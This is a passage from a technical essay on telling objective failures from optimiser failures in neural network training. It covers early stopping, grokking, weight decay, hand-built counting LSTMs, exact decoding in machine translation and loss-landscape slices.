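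Well and colleagues reply that the method has no prior in the standard sense, because it only gives the network favourable starting weights and doesn't change the objective. They also argue that a looser reading, in which the system as a whole acts like a Bayesian learner, has serious problems of its own. Their third reply, based on experiments, is that genuine Bayesian learners don't overfit as this network does.

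The derivation by Grant and colleagues supports part of this criticism. A belief about which languages are likely shouldn't depend on how long training runs, but Q depends on the number of steps, as well as the learning rate and the inputs. In the earlier single-weight example, with a curvature of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, stopping after 50 steps matches a penalty of strength 0.153, and stopping after 500 steps matches one of 0.0007. Training ten times longer makes the prior about 230 times weaker.

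The exact match also holds only for linear regression with squared error. For a nonlinear network, Grant and colleagues claim only that the stopped weights are a peak of some implicit posterior, the distribution that a Bayesian would hold after seeing the data. This leaves the prior unknown. It could be a preference for simple languages or something quite different.

McCoy and Griffiths tested whether the content of meta-training mattered by leaving out one ingredient of the training languages at a time. Without recursion, the rule that builds nested strings such as aaabbb, the network needed more examples to learn eight languages that require recursion. Without synchrony, a rule that makes separate parts of a string match, it did worse on eight languages that require both rules. So the content of meta-training affected what the network could learn quickly. The effects on English were less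 predictable. McCoy and Griffiths had expected synchrony to explain why the network found a repeated sentence easier to predict, but removing it made no clear difference.

These tests can't distinguish a preference for simplicity from a set of useful tools. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, ran experiments that can. They built 5,000 languages spread evenly over a range of description lengths, then meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on simple ones and others mostly on complex ones. If meta-training passes on a preference for simplicity, the first group should have learned new languages better, but the two groups did about equally well.

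They also meta-trained networks on a single language, shuffling the symbols in each episode. One language that requires counting, such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, could help as much as all 5,000, even though a prior concentrated on one language should be nearly useless for learning others. Languages that a device with a fixed number of states can handle helped little. GRUs, a related type of network that can't keep an unbounded counter, gained nothing from meta-training.

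Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training puts mechanisms such as counters into the starting weights. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't look inside the networks for a counter, and their "complex" languages were only moderately complex. Still, their conclusion fits the aⁿbⁿ results well, since a counter already in the starting weights would explain how a network that saw only strings up to n = 4 could count correctly to 51. It might also explain why longer training is risky, because the loss on ten strings doesn't depend on whether the counter works beyond them.

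### When longer training finds the better solution

In other cases, early stopping does harm. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained image classifiers on data with some deliberately wrong labels. For large networks, the test error fell, rose as training began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. For medium-sized networks, it fell and rose but did not fall again, so it was better to stop early. The loss function was the same, but the apparent need for early stopping depended on the size of the network.

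A more extreme case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly and generalises only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on arithmetic tables. On division modulo 97, with half of the table held out, the network reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Any ordinary patience rule would have stopped training long before that and kept a network that had barely generalised.

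Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, made this late improvement much easier to get. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why it could. Suppose that the objective is cross-entropy plus 0.001 times the sum of the squared weights. Memorising adds 1 to that sum for each training example, while the general rule needs a total of 500 regardless of the number of examples. Both fit the training data, so their cross-entropy is about zero and only the penalty separates them:

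| Training examples | Objective, memorising | Objective, general rule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

With 2,000 examples, the general rule scores better on the objective than the memorising solution, even if training finds the memorising solution first because it is easier to reach. With 300 examples, the memorising solution wrongly scores better on the same objective. Without the penalty, the two solutions score equally.

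Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) gave an explanation of this kind in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They argued that the general solution produces equally confident answers with smaller weights than memorising does, and that memorising needs larger weights as the dataset grows. They therefore predicted, and confirmed in experiments, that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it trained further on too small a dataset.

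Grokking can also happen without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that rounding explains many of the cases where it doesn't. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by making its outputs larger. Eventually the computer rounds the loss on those examples to exactly zero, the gradient disappears and learning stops, which amounts to unintended early stopping. When the researchers changed the function that turns outputs into probabilities to prevent this rounding, networks generalised without weight decay.

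Plotting the whole objective makes some of these cases easier to recognise. With weight decay, the training cross-entropy can be close to zero for most of the run while the penalty is still falling, which is a sign that training hasn't finished. A plot of only the cross-entropy and validation loss would look like ordinary overfitting.

Longer training would probably not have helped McCoy and Griffiths's network, which was trained on ten strings. Arithmetic tables contain no noise, so the correct rule fits every training example perfectly and no other solution can fit better. A random sample of aⁿbⁿ strings is noisy, and a network that memorises it has a strictly lower cross-entropy on that sample than the exact solution. Unless the objective contains a penalty that outweighs this advantage, there is no reason to expect longer training to lead back to the exact solution.

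### Repeated text and stronger weight decay

Large language models have mostly avoided this problem because they seldom see the same text many times. That may change, because the computing power used for pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text) has been growing about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text has been growing by about 3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train when text is limited but computing power is plentiful. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

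With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the loss on held-out text began to rise after too many epochs. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs. If these were the only runs, next-word prediction on repeated text would look like an objective that needs early stopping.

Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs together:

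| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, the loss on held-out text fell steadily as models grew. This agrees with theory for regression, which predicts that a well-tuned penalty removes the rise in test loss that double descent can produce as models grow. Much of the apparent fault in the training recipe was due to a far too weak penalty. This case fits Abudy and colleagues' suspicion about the regularisation term better than a general complaint about cross-entropy.

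But the length of training still mattered with the stronger penalty. When Kim and colleagues searched for values of the three settings where changing any one would make the model worse, the best number of epochs was still only 8 or 16. In the linear regressions that Sonthalia and colleagues analysed, by contrast, early stopping no longer helped once the L2 penalty was strong enough. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the penalty and early stopping seem to have partly different effects.

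Two details complicate the comparison. Kim and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over each run, so a run planned for 8 epochs is different from a run planned for 16 and stopped halfway. They also used AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. This is similar to an L2 penalty but not identical, so they only approximately moved the regularization into the objective.

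The best length of training also depends on how people use the model. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately and averaged their outputs, which gave better predictions than a single larger model. The best recipe for a large group of models used more epochs and less weight decay than the best recipe for one model. Each member overfitted more, but the predicted loss for an unlimited number of members fell from 3.34 to 3.27.

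## Building a known good solution and comparing its score

Longer training shows how an objective ranks the networks that training reaches, but not how it would score the intended solution. If someone can build a network that solves the task, they can easily check this by computing the objective for that network and the trained one on the same data and seeing which value is lower.

### The comparison rule

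Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this comparison the Optimization Verification test. In his example, someone says "I love machine learning" and a speech recogniser writes "I love robots". The recogniser uses a formula to score possible sentences and an approximate search to find the one with the highest score. To find out which part failed, the developer compares the scores of the two sentences. If the correct one scores higher, the search missed a higher-scoring sentence. If it scores the same or lower, a better search won't help, because the formula is wrong.

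Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, apply the same test to trained weights. A team wants to filter spam with logistic regression, but a support vector machine (SVM), another linear classifier, does better on the measure the team cares about. Both classifiers have one weight per feature, so the team can put the SVM's weights into the objective for logistic regression and see how they score. For a loss J, where lower is better, the rule is:

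- J(good solution) < J(trained solution): the optimiser failed.
- J(good solution) ≥ J(trained solution): the objective failed.

Ng counts a tie as a failure of the objective, since a good objective would rank the better solution strictly first. The good solution doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as it is clearly better than the trained one. For a program that learns to fly a helicopter, Ng compares its cost with that of a human pilot. (The slides first ask whether the program flies well in the simulator. If it does and then fails in the air, the simulator is to blame.)

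By this rule, the optimiser failed when Well and colleagues trained their network on 100,000 strings, because the exact solution would have had a lower loss.

The rule is incomplete in both cases. If the good solution scores better than the trained one, the optimiser has failed, but the objective may also be faulty, because a third, worse solution could score better than both and a stronger optimiser might find it. If the good solution scores worse, the objective misranks this pair, but another version of the good solution might still score better than the trained one. This second possibility matters a lot for neural networks, because many different weight settings produce the same behaviour.

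A single comparison can also be a fluke. Ng recommends repeating the test on many errors and counting how many come from the scoring formula and how many from the search. If the scoring formula causes 95% of the mistakes, improving the search can fix at most 5% of them. For trained networks, the equivalent is to repeat the comparison with several seeds and settings.

### An LSTM that counts

Lan and colleagues built their known good solution for aⁿbⁿ by hand, following a general recipe by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav. It is an LSTM with three memory values. At each step, an LSTM computes three gates, each between 0 and 1, and a candidate update g between −1 and 1. It then updates its memory c and its output values h:

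c_new = f · c_old + i · g

h = o · tanh(c_new)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i sets how much of the update enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. Each gate is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

The third memory value is the counter. Its candidate update has a weight of +127 from the symbol a and −127 from b. Since tanh(127) is practically 1, each a adds 1 and each b subtracts 1. The start symbol sets the other two memory values to 1 in the same way, and they stay there.

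The input and forget gates have a bias of 127, which saturates them at practically 1. The forget gate has to be saturated because if its value f were 0.99, an a read 100 steps earlier would count for only 0.37, and the count would be wrong for long strings. With both gates saturated, the memory after any symbol is [1, 1, number of a's − number of b's].

**The mask.** Each output gate has a weight of 254 from one symbol and a bias of −127. It therefore gets +127 when that symbol is the current one and −127 otherwise, so exactly one of the three gates is open at a time. This gives a different pattern of output values for each situation in a string:

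| Situation | Output values h | Target probabilities (end, a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| After the start symbol | 0.76, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 |
| After an a | 0, 0.76, 0 | 0, 0.7, 0.3 |
| After a b, some a's still unmatched | 0, 0, 0.76 or more | 0, 0, 1 |
| After the last b | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The value 0.76 is tanh(1).

**The output layer.** Lan and colleagues built this layer by working backwards from the target probabilities. The final step, softmax, turns three scores z into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of the three e^z values. If the scores are the logarithms of the target probabilities, softmax returns those probabilities. Zero has no logarithm, so they first added 1/16,383 to every target.

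There are four situations but only three output values. After the last b, all three values are 0 and only the output layer's biases affect the scores, so the biases are set to the logarithms for that situation. Each of the other three situations has its own set of weights, equal to its logarithms minus the biases, divided by 0.76. When two or more a's are unmatched, the third output value is above 0.76 and the scores overshoot, which is harmless because it only raises the probability the network gives b.

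The finished network got every predictable symbol right up to n = 1,500, and Lan and colleagues say it can be shown to be correct for any n. That claim has two small qualifications, neither of which matters for this comparison. Softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the network gives the certain symbols a probability of about 99.99%. The counter also stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic leaves it unchanged.

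### Other ways to get a known good solution

Few people would want to design a network like this for every task, so one alternative is to let a search find it and then check the result. For four of their six languages, Abudy and colleagues used networks from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates a population of networks and keeps the best. They built the other two by hand and tested them. They counted a network as correct only if it matched the true probabilities of all the symbols, which is stricter than requiring it to rank the right symbol first.

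A compiler can also produce the known good solution. Tracr turns programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. *ALTA* (2024) describes a similar compiler that supports loops. It also introduces a check for whether parts of the program could be removed without changing any prediction on the training set. If they could, the full program has the same training loss as a simpler one that may fail on other inputs.

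Language models can now write weights too. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gave a model plain-language specifications of tasks such as validating card numbers or finding the day of the week for a date. The model wrote a short Python program that set all the weights of a small network, without any training data. The researchers then tried to prove that the network was correct in the 32-bit arithmetic it runs in.

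Testing every input isn't always such a proof, because computers round when they add, and the rounding can depend on the order of addition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that no rounding occurs if the weights and inputs are whole numbers or short binary fractions and the sums stay below 2²⁴ in suitable units. An exhaustive test is then a proof whatever the order of addition. The card-number network has 10¹⁶ possible inputs, too many to test one by one, but they lead to only 145 distinct internal states, which a computer can check in a tenth of a second.

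They certified 12 of 15 networks this way. The day-of-week network, one of the 12, needed a repair first because the model had recalled a constant incorrectly, which put every date off by one day. Of 30 networks for newly invented specifications, 25 passed on the first attempt. The other five computed taxes and were within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar.

Known good solutions are therefore much easier to build than they were when Lan and colleagues built theirs, at least for small tasks with a complete specification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same architectures by gradient descent on ten of the tasks, and proved two reasons why such training can fail. If an input is never active in the training data, more data of the same kind can't train the network to handle it. Without a penalty, this is a tie, because the training loss is the same whatever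 the weights from that input are. For checksums like the one on card numbers, the gradient barely depends on which checksum the network is supposed to learn, which suggests an optimiser failure. The proofs cover two of the five kinds of failure they saw, and comparing scores would be a natural way to classify the other three.

### The scores for aⁿbⁿ

Lan and colleagues ran a grid search over 3,360 configurations of standard training, all with the same architecture as the hand-built network. The search combined four training set sizes, five random seeds, seven penalties (none, or L1 or L2 at a strength λ of 0.1, 0.5 or 1), four dropout rates, three early-stopping rules and two ways to set the starting weights.

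The network with the lowest validation loss used early stopping with a patience of two epochs, no penalty and no dropout. Its counter almost works, but it first fails at n = 73. There, one of its memory values rises with the a's and falls with the b's, but it doesn't reach 73 and ends slightly below zero. The network also gets the probabilities at the start of the string slightly wrong, probably because it fitted the random frequencies of short strings in its sample.

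The table compares three networks. Each figure is again the lowest training loss that Lan and colleagues found at or close to a network.

| Objective | Hand-built | Best trained, with early stopping | Best trained, without early stopping or a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 · L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 · L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |

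The hand-built network never has the lowest loss, although it does have the best description length. By Ng's rule, all three objectives failed, but for different reasons.

With plain cross-entropy, the hand-built network and the early-stopped one have the same loss to three digits. The network trained without early stopping has a loss about 0.001 lower than the hand-built network's, although its test accuracy was the lowest of the three. Every exact network has the same loss, because cross-entropy depends only on the predictions and all exact networks make the same ones.

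The gap of 0.001 is about what we should expect from sampling noise. The training set contains roughly 5,400 predictions, so 0.001 per prediction adds up to about 5 nats. In the coin example, fitting p to the sample improved the total score by half a nat on average. At that rate, fitting ten parameters to noise would gain 5 nats, and this LSTM has 108 parameters. So the first row shows that plain cross-entropy misranks solutions on this sample, as it almost always does, but is not evidence of a deeper fault.

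### How much depends on the constant 127

The gaps in the other two rows are much larger, a factor of 15 for L1 and almost 900 for L2, but they come almost entirely from the penalties. The hand-built network has large weights mainly because Lan and colleagues chose the constant 127. They needed a number large enough to saturate the gates and took the largest that fits in seven bits, which also keeps the description length short. They had no reason to keep the L1 or L2 penalty low.

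We can recalculate the penalties for any constant k. In the published construction, the absolute values of the weights and biases that contain k sum to 19k, and the output layer adds about 95. The squares sum to about 25k² + 1,104. For k = 127, the L1 sum is about 2,500 and the L2 sum is about 404,000. For the early-stopped network, the table implies an L1 sum of about 163 and an L2 sum of about 419.

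Even a tiny L1 penalty determines which network scores better. The two networks' cross-entropies differ by less than 0.001 and their L1 sums by about 2,350, so the penalty outweighs the difference in fit once λ exceeds 0.001/2,350, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷. The weakest penalty in the grid search was more than 200,000 times as strong.

All the penalties in the grid search were so strong that we can learn little about L1 or L2 in general from the comparison. A network with all its weights at zero gives each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3 at every step, so its cross-entropy is log 3, or 1.10, and its penalty is 0. At λ = 0.1, this network scores better than all three networks in the table, including the two trained ones, even though it ignores its input.

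At this penalty strength, no redesign of the hand-built network could bring its loss below 1.10. Between the second-to-last b and the last one, the network has to switch from giving b nearly all the probability to giving it to the end symbol. Matching the hand-built network's probabilities takes a score gap of 9.7 in favor of b, then 9.7 in favor of the end symbol. Because the output values stay between −1 and 1, the absolute values of the output weights must sum to at least 9.7. The L1 penalty on those weights alone brings the loss to at least 0.358 + 0.97 = 1.33. A similar calculation shows that no redesign would succeed under L2 at 0.1 either.

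Lan and colleagues are right about the L1 and L2 objectives they tested, and their verdict holds for every network as certain as theirs. Of their 3,360 configurations, 2,880 used one of these penalties and 480 used none. The penalties were far too strong, so it is no surprise that the winner came from the 480. They never tried a moderate penalty, the remedy that the results on linear regression would suggest.

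With weaker penalties, the constant starts to matter. A constant of 20 would also saturate the gates, since σ(20) rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the counter works as before. The L1 sum falls from about 2,500 to 475, and the L2 sum from 404,000 to about 11,000. The table shows the total loss with L1 at three strengths.

| λ | All weights zero | Early-stopped network | Hand-built, constant 20 | Hand-built, constant 127 |
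|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 16.7 | 47.9 | 251 |
| 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 2.87 |
| 0.0001 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

At λ = 0.001, the choice of constant reverses one of the rankings. The version with 127 scores worse than the network that ignores its input, while the version with 20 scores better, even though both versions make the same predictions. Anyone who tested only the version with 127 would conclude that the objective ranks a useless network above a perfect one.

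The early-stopped network still scores better in every row, but by much less. Its L1 sum is now about a third of the hand-built network's instead of a fifteenth. Using a constant of 10 for the candidate update and the output gates would reduce the hand-built network's sums further, to about 345 for L1 and 5,400 for L2, compared with 163 and 419 for the early-stopped network. This would shift the predicted probabilities by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. I don't know how much lower a careful designer could get the sums. Lan and colleagues didn't try to find out, because they didn't design the network to minimize the penalty. Training with a weak L1 penalty would probably also bring the trained network's L1 sum below 163.

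The comparison therefore needs the correct network with the lowest objective. An arbitrary correct network is conclusive only if its objective is lower than the trained network's. In that case the optimiser failed, and finding a better correct network would only widen the gap. If its objective is higher, the result is provisional until someone finds a correct network that scores lower than the trained one or proves, as with the 9.7 above, that none does.

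Networks written by people or language models are particularly likely to be among the more heavily penalized members of the class. Abudy and colleagues found that their hand-built network for arithmetic formulas took 967 bits to write down, and that a search could reduce this to 431 with practically the same fit to test data. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a game-playing network written by a language model in which only 815 of 20,486 weights are non-zero, but the weights into its second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so that the units behave like on/off switches. These weights would give the network a very large L2 penalty, even though the choice to make them so large has nothing to do with how well it plays.

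### When better search made translations worse

Machine translation is a second case, in which researchers could compare one output with every possible alternative. A translation model of the late 2010s gave each possible translation a probability, and the system then searched for the most probable one, a step called decoding. Here the objective is the model's probability, the optimiser is the search, and the solutions are sentences instead of weights.

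With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are more possible translations of up to 20 pieces than atoms in the observable universe. Systems couldn't score them all, so they used beam search, which builds a translation from left to right and keeps only the few most probable beginnings at each step. Oddly, keeping more beginnings often gave worse translations.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found out why by building an exact search. Because each additional word can only lower a translation's probability, the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one so far and still find the most probable translation. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU in the table measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

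| Search | BLEU | Best-scoring translation missed | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one beginning) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (keeps ten) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that, for more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation. Beam search gave decent results because it failed to find the empty translation. They concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

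This is the early stopping argument again, with a weak search in place of a short training run. But the evidence is much stronger than for aⁿbⁿ, because an exact search compares the empty translation with every correct one. Nobody can object that the researchers happened to pick a correct translation that scores badly.

A popular fix was to divide a translation's log-probability by its length, so that short translations lost their advantage. On the roughly half of the sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could test this, exact search no longer favoured empty outputs, and its BLEU score rose from 27.2 to 36.4. Ordinary beam search, which is approximate, still scored slightly higher with the original objective, at 37.0.

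### What was wrong with the objective

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that when a translation model gives an empty translation the highest probability, the search for the single most probable translation is to blame more than the model or its training. Translations drawn at random from a model's probabilities had roughly the right lengths and a fairly natural choice of words. Beam search reproduced these properties less well and usually gave translations that were too short. The probability was also spread very thinly across translations. On text similar to the training data, the distinct translations among 1,000 samples together covered an average of 16% to 58% of the total probability, depending on the language pair.

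A good model's most probable output can be bad. Suppose that a model splits 99% of its probability equally among 1,000 good translations and gives the remaining 1% to an empty one. Each good translation has a probability of 0.099%, so the empty one is about ten times as probable as any of them. Sampling from this model produces a good translation 99% of the time, but searching for the highest-scoring output always returns the empty one.

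Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that this can happen even to a perfectly trained model if its training data contain a little noise. They imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, and data in which one of ten bad outputs sometimes replaces the abstract. For a good abstract to remain the most probable output, the rate of such errors must stay below about 8 in 10³⁰, which no real dataset achieves. In their experiments, the most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences in a Chinese–English translation model, and for 70.7% of prompts in LLaMA-7B, a general language model. The most probable translations of a fixed length were nearly always fluent and relevant, provided the length was sufficient.

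On this view, cross-entropy training worked, because the model learned the probabilities in the data. The mistake came later, when people used those probabilities to score single translations. That fits the length results of Stahlberg and Byrne, who got their highest BLEU when they restricted exact search to the length of the human translation.

Changing the training loss can solve the problem too. *Jam or Cream First?* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2022) replaced the usual loss with one that treats each possible next word as a separate yes-or-no question. The probabilities no longer have to sum to 1, so several good translations can all score highly. On German-to-English translation with exact search, BLEU rose from 23.7 to 39.1. With beam search, the old and new losses scored almost the same, 39.6 and 39.3, so a comparison using only beam search would have missed the improvement.

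Both remedies match the score to how the search uses it. Eikema and Aziz keep the training loss and change how the system chooses a translation, while Stahlberg and Kumar keep the search and change the loss. Ng's test can show that the score is at fault, but not whether to change the loss or the way the system chooses a translation.

### How decoding has changed since

Most of the field went in the first direction. As Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, describe it, a widely used approach now generates many candidate translations at random and then picks one with a separate score. There are two main ways to pick:

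- **Reranking** uses a model that estimates the quality of each candidate from the source sentence.
- **Minimum Bayes risk decoding** picks the candidate that is most similar, on average, to all the others.

The second method, which Eikema and Aziz had recommended, avoids empty translations because an empty translation resembles none of the other outputs, even though it may be the most probable single one.

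With these scores, more search usually helps. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues generated 1,024 candidates per sentence. About 60% of the sentences reached at least 95% of their possible gain with 128 candidates, and many of the rest kept improving with more. For minimum Bayes risk decoding, they measured the gain with the same metric they used to choose among candidates, so part of it may not reflect human judgments of quality.

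The old problem returns when a system goes back to the old score. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compares two scores for beam search in recent language models, using the same models and search algorithm for both. One is perplexity, which is based on the model's own probabilities, and the other comes from a process reward model, which rates the steps of an answer. The table shows the change in percentage points when the search keeps four candidates instead of one.

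| Model | Scored by perplexity | Scored by a process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The paper's explanation is overestimation. Every score contains some error, and a wider search is more likely to find a candidate whose score is too high by luck. A noisy score therefore becomes a worse target as the search widens, even if it ranks typical candidates reasonably well.

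The newer scores also have faults. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) had language models revise their translations repeatedly, then used a quality score to pick the best version. Human readers found the results more fluent and natural, but the translations could become less accurate when the models used a lot of compute.

A score can also become less useful as the systems improve. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested several established quality metrics on sets of eight translations from systems in the 2025 round of an annual translation competition. The metrics picked the translation that human experts had rated highest in 11% to 18% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random choice. For its 2026 entry, the team instead used a language model that compared the translations in pairs. This worked better,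 but it still picked the experts' favourite in only 36% of cases for Russian and 20% for Chinese.

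## Exploring the loss around both solutions

Comparing the losses of two networks shows which one the objective ranks higher, but not whether training would stay at the correct network after reaching it. That depends on the loss of nearby networks. If a neighbour of the correct network has a lower loss but makes more mistakes, the objective misranks the two, and training could drift to the worse one. A neighbour might also be just as correct and have a lower loss, which would mean the known good solution was an unlucky choice.

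### How to take a slice

Lan and colleagues explored the neighbourhoods of their aⁿbⁿ networks with a method from Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. Each network has 108 parameters, so it is a point in a space of 108 dimensions. Nobody can plot that, but we can plot the loss on a flat slice through the point:

f(α, β) = L(θ + αδ + βη)

Here θ is the list of the network's weights, L is the objective, and δ and η are two directions, each a list of 108 numbers. The procedure is:

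1. Draw every number in δ and η at random from a normal distribution.
2. Rescale both directions neuron by neuron. For the group of weights leading into one neuron, divide that part of the direction by its own length and multiply it by the length of the weights themselves.
3. Let α and β each take 51 equally spaced values from −1 to 1. This gives 2,601 networks.
4. Compute the objective for each network and mark the lowest.
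5. Rebuild the lowest-scoring network and measure its accuracy on the test strings.

Step 2 matters because weights differ in size. In the hand-built network, the weights into each output gate have a length of 254, while those into each unit of the output layer have a length of about 17. Changing every weight by 1 would not affect the gates but would noticeably change the output probabilities. After rescaling, one grid step changes each group of weights by 4% of its length.

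### The slices under L1 and L2

With both L1 and L2 penalties, Lan and colleagues found networks with a lower loss than the hand-built one, and concluded that training with either penalty would lead away from it to worse networks. The table gives the test accuracy of the network with the lowest loss in each slice. At the centres of the slices, the hand-built network gets 100% and the early-stopped one 77.3%.

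| Penalty | λ | Lowest point around the hand-built network | Lowest point around the early-stopped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 100% | 77.2% |
| L1 | 0.5 | 96.2% | 77.2% |
| L1 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| L2 | 0.1 | 99.87% | 77.2% |
| L2 | 0.5 | 99.87% | 70.4% |
| L2 | 1.0 | 99.87% | 70.4% |

In the first row, the neighbour with the lowest loss is still perfect on the test. Its loss is 250, slightly below the 251 we calculate for the hand-built network. So at this strength, the L1 slice provides no evidence that the objective gives a lower loss to a worse network.

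The L2 figure of 99.87% again corresponds to one mistake per string, and the published weights suggest why. In the hand-built network, the weight from the start symbol to the counter is zero. But it belongs to the same group as the +127 for a and the −127 for b, so moving along the slice changes it too. A single grid step typically changes it by about 4. Since tanh(4) is almost 1, the counter then starts at about 1 or −1 instead of 0, and the network ends its strings one b too late or too early.

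Ending every string too late would raise such a neighbour's cross-entropy from 0.36 to roughly 1.6, but its L2 penalty is about 3,200 lower even with λ = 0.1, so its total loss is lower. The lowest losses for the three L2 strengths are 37,200, 186,000 and 372,000, almost exactly proportional to λ. These slices therefore show almost only the penalty, and the accuracy of the lowest point depends largely on which random directions were drawn.

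Almost any network that someone built or trained without the penalty would fail this test, because the penalty falls whenever the weights shrink and nearly every slice contains networks with smaller weights. The L2 slices prove that the objective misranks particular pairs of networks, but we already knew that at these strengths a network with all its weights at zero scores better on it.

Around the early-stopped network, all the slices looked smooth and bowl-shaped, and the hand-built network's loss was far above them under L1 and L2. Around the best network from the runs without early stopping, the lowest points under the two penalties had accuracies of 87% to 96%, compared with 65% for the network itself. The higher accuracies might mean that a penalty improved the network's counting, but a network that seldom ends a string also scores well on this measure.

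### A counter with a complete description

A hand-built LSTM is only one of many correct networks. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, avoided this problem by studying a network so small that they could describe every correct setting of its counter. The network has one recurrent unit, which reads a string of opening and closing brackets and should have the value 0 exactly when no opening bracket is still unmatched. Its value h starts at 0 and changes as follows:

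- after an opening bracket, h_new = max(0, a + U · h)
- after a closing bracket, h_new = max(0, b + U · h)

The function max(0, x) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The weight U sets how much of the old value carries over, and a and b combine the weights for each bracket with the unit's bias. Because h can't go below zero, surplus closing brackets have no effect, and the theorem allows for this.

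The theorem states that the unit counts exactly if and only if U = 1, a = −b and a > 0. One direction is easy. Under these conditions, each opening bracket adds a and each closing bracket subtracts a, so h is always a times the number of unmatched opening brackets. The other direction, with the steps of the published proof slightly rearranged, goes like this:

1. One opening bracket must leave h above 0, so a > 0. A closing bracket on its own must leave h at 0, so b ≤ 0.
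2. Two opening brackets give h = a(1 + U), which must be positive, so 1 + U > 0. After one closing bracket, h must still be positive, so b + U · a(1 + U) > 0. Since b isn't positive, U must be. One opening and one closing bracket must give 0, so b ≤ −U · a, which makes b negative.
3. Suppose U < 1. However many opening brackets the unit reads, h stays below a/(1 − U), and every closing bracket lowers it by at least |b| until it reaches 0. Some fixed number of closing brackets therefore always brings h to 0, even when more opening brackets came before them. The unit fails.
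4. Suppose U > 1. After n opening and n closing brackets, the formula gives h = (aUⁿ + b)(1 + U + … + Uⁿ⁻¹). For large n, aUⁿ exceeds |b|, so h is positive although every bracket has a partner. The unit fails again, so U = 1.
5. With U = 1, n opening and n closing brackets require n(a + b) ≤ 0. With one closing bracket fewer, na + (n − 1)b must be positive for every n, which is possible only if a + b ≥ 0. So a = −b.

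### The lowest loss on a fine grid

El-Naggar and colleagues then kept b at −1 and varied the other two numbers, U and a, around their correct values. U ran from 0.9995 to 1.0005 in steps of 0.0001, and a from 0.98 to 1.02 in steps of 0.004. For each of the 121 combinations, they measured where the network first went wrong on strings of 1,000 brackets. They also measured its squared error and binary cross-entropy (cross-entropy for a yes-or-no answer) on strings of 2 to 50 brackets.

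Only the network at the centre of the grid made no mistakes on the long strings. Under both loss functions, the lowest loss was elsewhere on the grid.

Overfitting to the training set can't explain this result, because the loss was measured on 5,000 validation strings and the networks on the grid were never trained. Random noise can't explain it either because, unlike in the aⁿbⁿ task, the preceding symbols fully determine the right answer at every position.

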